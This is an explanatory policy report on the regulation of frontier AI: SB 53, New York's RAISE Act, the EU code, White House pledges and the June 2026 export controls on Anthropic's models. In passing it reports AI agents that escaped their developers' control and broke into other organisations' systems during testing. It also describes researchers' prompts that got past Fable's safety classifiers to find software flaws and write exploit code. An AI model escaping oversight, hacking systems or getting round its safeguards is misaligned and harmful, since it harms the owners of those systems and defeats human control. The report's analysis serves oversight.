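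Attorney General Rob Bonta then used older powers. In September he opened a formal investigation into the attack. The California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November Bonta sued. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the UCL and public nuisance law but not SB 53. However, the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles an SB 53 violation.

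Suing under the UCL rather than SB 53 makes sense even though the UCL's fines are much lower. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation by each defendant. SB 53 provides only for a penalty, while the state's claims in this suit also allow a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. The state also doesn't have to show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage to argue that OpenAI misled the public.

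The state's investigation also produced a figure that SB 53's reporting rules had not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Most or all of these incidents may have fallen outside the act's definition, so the difference does not prove that OpenAI hid anything it had a legal duty to reveal. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the full set. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state describing OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information".

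### New York's RAISE Act

When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York soon followed that blueprint. Its legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule a company could have violated while fully following its own framework.

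Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act into line with SB 53 and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish frameworks and, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk, "adhere to" them.

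New York's law differs from California's SB 53 mainly in who supervises it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will be able to write detailed rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) calls some of the remaining differences "a marked departure". The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* adds that large developers will file disclosure statements with the office and fund it. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, about a tenth of the penalties the legislature first approved. Private parties cannot sue under the act.

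The new office's rulemaking power could weaken companies' incentive to write vague frameworks. If the office sets the minimum a framework must contain, a company will gain less by promising little, though how much less depends on the office's rules.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act instead directly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

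The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. No company has to sign it. Under Article 55 of the Act, a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until European technical standards exist. A provider that does not rely on the code must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

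The code's safety and security chapter requires each signatory to write a framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must define measurable risk tiers for these risks based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It must justify the tiers, estimate when its future models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and explain which safeguards it will use at each tier. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria.

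A company that signs the code therefore has less room to be vague than under SB 53. It still chooses where each tier begins, but the code requires the tiers to be measurable. Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators assess their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found.

The Commission receives the framework and a detailed report on each model, while the public may see only summaries. A rival or a plaintiff is therefore less likely to use an unflattering finding. SB 53 also lacks the code's rule that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

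Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act, but Meta must still comply with the Act. According to its guidelines, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while companies that don't sign may have to explain their methods in more detail and answer more requests for information.

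Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and examine models, and it can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
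| What binds the company | Its own framework | Its own framework | The Act, with the code as a way to show compliance |
| Enforcer | California's Attorney General | New York's Attorney General, with rules from the financial regulator | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A signatory that breaks its framework does not automatically break the AI Act. The Commission would still have to show that the company failed in a legal duty, such as reducing systemic risk. But voluntary commitments can have legal consequences in two ways. When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 requires it to consider the company's commitments under the code. And if a company under scrutiny offers specific measures against a serious risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to make that offer binding.

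### Little verification, but less silent retreat

Critics object that such laws mostly check companies against documents the companies wrote themselves. Johnston said SB 53 basically just requires companies to adopt "a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

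The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports this objection. SB 53 requires no outside audit, so the two groups that examined the incident, METR and Redwood Research, needed OpenAI's permission. Their review covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity weeks earlier. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards or response had been adequate, which is what determines whether a company has followed its framework. Calvin argued that the audits in SB 1047 might have helped prevent such incidents, although nobody can know what those audits would have found.

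Supporters can reply that SB 53 makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly. Before 2026, a company could change its framework without telling anyone, but now it has to publish any material change and give a reason. According to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, as KQED reports, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain red lines. SB 53 does not forbid this, but it gives critics a dated text to compare with the old one and a stated reason to dispute.

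This defence works better for edits than for reinterpretations. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI did not acknowledge changing its framework, but said what an ambiguous passage had always meant. The Midas Project could challenge this because both the framework and the system card were public, but OpenAI had published such documents before any law required them. SB 53 added a possible penalty and an official who could demand the company's internal records. Since the Attorney General has not said whether he investigated, it is hard to tell how much these additions mattered.

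Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, defends SB 53 as the strongest bill the governor would sign. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the attack they have called for strengthening SB 53.

### Challenges from Washington and the courts

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that New York's act became law only days later. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. SB 53 does not apply where a federal statute or regulation overrides it. It also allows California to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own,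 if the federal one is at least as strict.

Trump's order also told officials to look for state laws that force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Companies have begun to make constitutional arguments too. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In April 2026, xAI also challenged Colorado's AI Act on constitutional grounds, as Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta*.

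The trade-secret argument is weaker against SB 53, because the law lets developers redact trade secrets. The speech argument is more serious, because in 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California found parts of two state disclosure laws likely unconstitutional. One, challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The other, challenged in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, required online businesses to assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful material. In both cases, the judges objected that the state was making companies express opinions on contested subjects.

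A developer could argue that SB 53 does the same by making a company describe its approach to catastrophic risk. California could answer that a framework describes a company's safety practices for its own product. Courts have more readily allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information of that kind, such as warnings on labels. Test results and release dates fit this category better than a company's view of which risks are catastrophic and how much risk is acceptable.

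The ban on misleading statements is easier to defend, because the First Amendment gives little protection to false claims about a product. If a court struck down only the duty to publish, SB 53's severability clause would keep the rest of the act in force. Companies would still be liable for misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but they could avoid much of that liability by publishing nothing.

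## White House pledges and federal proposals, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI companies have signed two sets of safety promises at the White House, the first under Joe Biden and the second under Donald Trump. Biden followed the first set with compulsory reporting, which Trump cancelled less than fifteen months later. Trump has asked the industry only for voluntary cooperation, though OpenAI and Anthropic have asked Congress for compulsory rules.

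### Eight promises with an expiry clause

Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) names the first seven companies to sign the voluntary commitments, on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight promises by AI companies. The companies would have staff and outsiders probe new models for dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming. They would share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They would also reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on each major model, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems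 such as cancer and climate change.

The companies intended to keep these promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The pledges were therefore meant to be replaced by law, but the clause doesn't specify how many of the same issues a law must cover to end them, or whether a state law counts. California's SB 53, for example, covers safety testing but not watermarks, so a company could argue that its testing promise has lapsed but its watermarking promise has not.

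The promises about particular models were also narrow. In the final text, they applied only to models more powerful than the best one the company had already made, so a company could release a weaker but still risky model without breaking these promises.

### What the October 2023 order made compulsory

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that turned parts of three promises into reporting duties. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies that were developing very capable models or intended to (Federal Register, 2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Until Commerce set its own definition, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that California later used in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological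 sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

| 2023 pledge | Reporting duty in the October 2023 order |
|---|---|
| Red-team new models | Report red-team results and the safety measures taken in response |
| Share information about risks with governments | Report current and planned training on an ongoing basis |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Report who holds the weights and how the company protects them |
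| The other five pledges | None in this part of the order |

Companies had to report on their precautions, but this part of the order set no minimum standard, so a company with poor security only had to describe it. The government's standards agency was to write guidance on red-teaming, and until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on subjects such as biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had nothing to report, so the order could discourage testing in the way that Polinsky and Shavell describe.

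The order took some of its content from the pledges, but its legal force did not depend on them. It applied to any developer above the limit, including those that had made no pledges.

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Another order that month, reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, revoked further policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". As a result, companies no longer had a general duty to give the government their test results or details of how they protect their model weights.

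The voluntary pledges outlasted the requirements in Biden's order because they had never depended on it. The AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body set up under Biden, also survived, although the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that in May 2026 CAISI made voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated similar agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI first made in 2024.

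### How well companies kept the pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on 30 indicators taken word for word from the eight pledges. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications through 2024 showed that it had done what the wording required. The study excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

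The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13% (four points). The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, possibly because the first signatories were more committed or because larger developers publish more.

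The sixteen companies scored lowest on the pledge to protect model weights, averaging 17%, or eight of 48 possible points across three indicators. Eleven scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight pledges was a general promise to publish reports on models, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some signatories also build few models of their own and so have few weights to protect. The scores measure what companies disclose, so they are better evidence of openness than of safety. Biden's order would have given the missing information about weights to officials but not to the public.

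The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed companies' behavior, because there is no record of what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be more specific, define what counts as proof, and require companies to publish evidence of compliance. These changes would make a broken pledge easier to detect, but also easier to use in court.

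### A voluntary review with a classified threshold

By the spring of 2026, models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. According to the analysis on Mondaq, these models led an administration that had resisted AI regulation to become involved. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a version that The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes as substantially narrower.

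Under the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified process for testing their cyber abilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

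The order sets deadlines for federal agencies but imposes no duties on AI developers. It also rules out using its review provisions to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Two law firms nevertheless warned clients not to treat it as harmless. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but says it creates significant institutions. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

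The licensing clause protects companies less than it appears to, because it limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. In the same month, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

On 4 August, officials presented the review framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

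People familiar with the talks disclosed some of the terms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but defines neither condition clearly. Companies were to submit models nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, and even the company's own staff would have limited access.

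The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This exempts their makers from a review, but smaller and open-source developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved". These developers could not check the rules or tell whether they could volunteer for a review. The omission also covers Chinese open-weight models, which worry US officials most. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Companies could legally decline to take part, so the description fits only if those that refused would lose government goodwill or customers.

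Government testing would make officials less dependent on a company's own admissions. But a company that voluntarily submits a model for testing may be giving the government grounds to restrict that model. The June order calls for confidentiality and for limits on how the government uses its access, but does not specify whether those limits would prevent an agency from acting on an alarming result. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot hold a company to its terms.

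### The "morally binding" commitment

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 29 September, after a White House lunch, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits. Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking. They are also to undergo outside assessments and have an independent board committee review reports on their controls.

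The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes him comparing it to a constitution. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and is therefore the most obvious federal agency to act when a company breaks a public promise.

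In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a path to self-regulation, though one that left some questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the commitment "a start".

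The new commitment is narrower than the 2023 pledges and focuses more on how a company governs itself. An audit or a board committee is easier to verify than a promise to take societal risks seriously. If the companies publicise these arrangements and then fail to set them up, a state attorney general could allege deception under state law, whatever the president calls the agreement.

### Companies propose powers over themselves

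On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the common core of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws and override those laws on the same risks, which it called "reverse federalism". CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release, and outside auditors would check each year whether large developers followed their own frameworks. Companies would remain liable for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour.

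CAISI could not block a release, however, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. No agreed methods exist for measuring some of the risks CAISI would have to evaluate, including loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. Khan warns that if Congress overrode state laws before those methods existed, companies could face no working rules, state or federal.

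Eight days later, Anthropic proposed stronger powers in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that transparency is no longer enough and that the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Civil penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, and only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal.

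In October, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.
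- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls.
- Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.
- Commerce would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other department or official could do so.

SB 53 uses the same figures to define which risks a company's framework must cover, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may stop a model. Unlike SB 53, the draft also requires the risk to be imminent.

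Anthropic had a practical reason to want such limits, because executive action had just taken two of its models off the market. The ban on action by other officials appears designed to prevent a repeat. A court hearing would let a company contest the evidence, and the company's public warning could not by itself justify a suspension, because Commerce would have to convince a judge that the danger was imminent. This could make candour less risky, but it could also delay action in an emergency or prevent action against a serious danger that was not yet imminent.

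Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that critics compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that Anthropic's draft made models much harder to block and allowed evaluators to certify themselves. The draft also let developers pay their evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

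Anthropic maintained that the draft bill represented its June proposals. The bill looks weaker on evaluators, because the June document called for governments and industry to set standards for them. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite this part because the wording was "not precise enough".

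In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. Unlike a power to block release, a power to block training could stop a dangerous model before it existed.

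### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Companies may support rules that are too expensive for smaller rivals, or write lenient rules for themselves.

Concern for smaller rivals has some basis. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it began to compete with the leaders. OpenAI promises in the blueprint to protect start-ups but does not specify where the threshold lies or who pays. Khan also warns that whichever company understands the technology best will be able to influence an agency that keeps updating its standards.

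Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this objection by exempting smaller companies and tying penalties to revenue, so the largest developers would face the largest fines. A power to block dangerous models would also threaten the leading companies first, because their models are the most capable. But a growing rival would have to meet the full requirements once it crossed the thresholds, and by then the leaders could have spread the cost over many more customers.

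The evidence that companies seek lenient rules is stronger. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not stop a release, and Anthropic's October draft set a high bar for government action while letting developers pay the evaluators. The proposals may still be sincere, and court review also protects companies against arbitrary officials. But because both proposals would replace some state rules, legislators should compare them with those rules as well as with having no federal law. Companies can also use their influence to prevent regulation, as Mitchell says technology leaders, including Sacks, did when they helped delay Trump's broader order in May.

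### Drafts of law and substitutes for it

The 2023 pledges showed which subjects the leading companies would accept as their responsibility, and Biden's executive order covered several of them. They probably did not cause the reporting duties that followed, because the White House was already developing the order when it announced the pledges, as Akin Gump reported at the time. OpenAI's blueprint later listed the pledges among the "building blocks" of a federal law.

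The Joint Commitment has so far been a substitute for federal legislation. Duball describes it as a stopgap, with Trump opposed to such legislation and Congress deadlocked on it. This resembles the strategy in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's economic model, where firms volunteer just enough to forestall a law. The resemblance is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were at the same time asking for a federal law to replace the growing set of state laws.

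A voluntary commitment that takes the place of a law can still become a model for one. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the commitment leaves room for later federal legislation, and company proposals for such a law already include the outside evaluations the commitment calls for. Neither set of promises became binding through its own wording. Biden had to use a separate legal power to compel reports, and when Trump withdrew Biden's order, only the companies' earlier promises remained.

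## The June 2026 export control order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing of AI models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public got Fable back on 1 July. Anthropic had spent the spring warning about what such models could do, and some commentators concluded that it had brought the licence requirement on itself.

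### A model held back, then released with safeguards

When Anthropic announced the first Mythos model on 7 April, it warned about the model's hacking abilities and held it back from wide release, letting selected organisations use it for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's separate dispute with the Pentagon, says Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving the model to outsiders. It also cites news reports that the NSA and NASA began using Mythos in April. Officials therefore first heard about the model's abilities from Anthropic, but could soon examine them directly.

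On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests too, so a user who got slightly past them would reach only harmless tasks.

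Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private groups and Anthropic's own staff tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic warned at the launch that narrower bypasses were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

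Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

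### The calls and the letter

Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June, before Commerce sent its letter. The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government acted "reluctantly". An official similarly told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get a pause (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*).

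Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a source close to Anthropic denied the company had refused to fix anything. According to the source, officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The two sides also dispute whether Anthropic told officials that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. Their accounts may conflict less than they appear to. If Anthropic asked for evidence before withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users, it could describe this as cooperation, while an official who wanted the model offline that afternoon could call it a refusal.

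In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to export or transfer the models to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person (Bloomberg, 2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. He warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he gave no evidence for this and did not describe the bypass.

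Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) promised to comply but called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that withdrawing a model over a narrow bypass would stop almost all new frontier model releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic supported government power to block unsafe models, but objected that this order had not followed a fair and transparent process.

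Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable had added nothing new. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and also thought the prompts supported defensive work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. But administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The public evidence favours Anthropic on the particular flaws, though the company's tests could not show what else the same technique might have unlocked.

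### The terms on which access returned

Commerce eased the restrictions in two steps. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and to its own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter left the restrictions on Fable unchanged. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, became available again first because officials could approve its users one organisation at a time.

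On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Government testers at CAISI examined the new safeguards and the ones in place when Commerce issued its order and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

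Lutnick's withdrawal letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them about significant bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for bypass severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate how much ability a technique unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

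Commerce kept the power to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the exact commitments remain undisclosed and that the letter sets no criteria for new controls and provides no right to a hearing or appeal.

### How Commerce treated access as an export

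The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian products and technology that also have military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Normally a company can look up whether its product needs a licence, but BIS can also privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that certain transactions now need one. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

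Lutnick's letter cited two powers. One lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. The other lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power.

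Commerce relied on the "deemed exports" rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the rule treats this as an export to that person's home country. An Indian engineer working in San Francisco could therefore need a licence to see controlled technology in their own office.

Each part of this reasoning is open to challenge. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country, including close allies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent". Four House members from both parties also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies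 (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

The most serious doubt is whether using a model remotely is an export. Fable users send prompts over the internet and receive answers, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the customer received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

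Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on huge numbers of its answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has warned about. But distillation resembles reconstructing source code from object code, which the rules do not treat as a release.

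Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might count as controlled technology. This could justify a control on dangerous answers, but Commerce restricted the models as a whole, and the argument does not obviously extend to harmless answers such as help with a recipe. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The analyses by Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review, which could draw on the letter's text, are more sceptical.

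Anthropic could get its models back without settling these questions, and it had good reason to negotiate instead. The Next Web (2026) reports that one customer, the American company Legion LegalTech, did sue on 23 June to have the order set aside. The company has employees in Canada who had lost access to Fable. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so there was little left for a judge to block.

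### A penalty for setting limits

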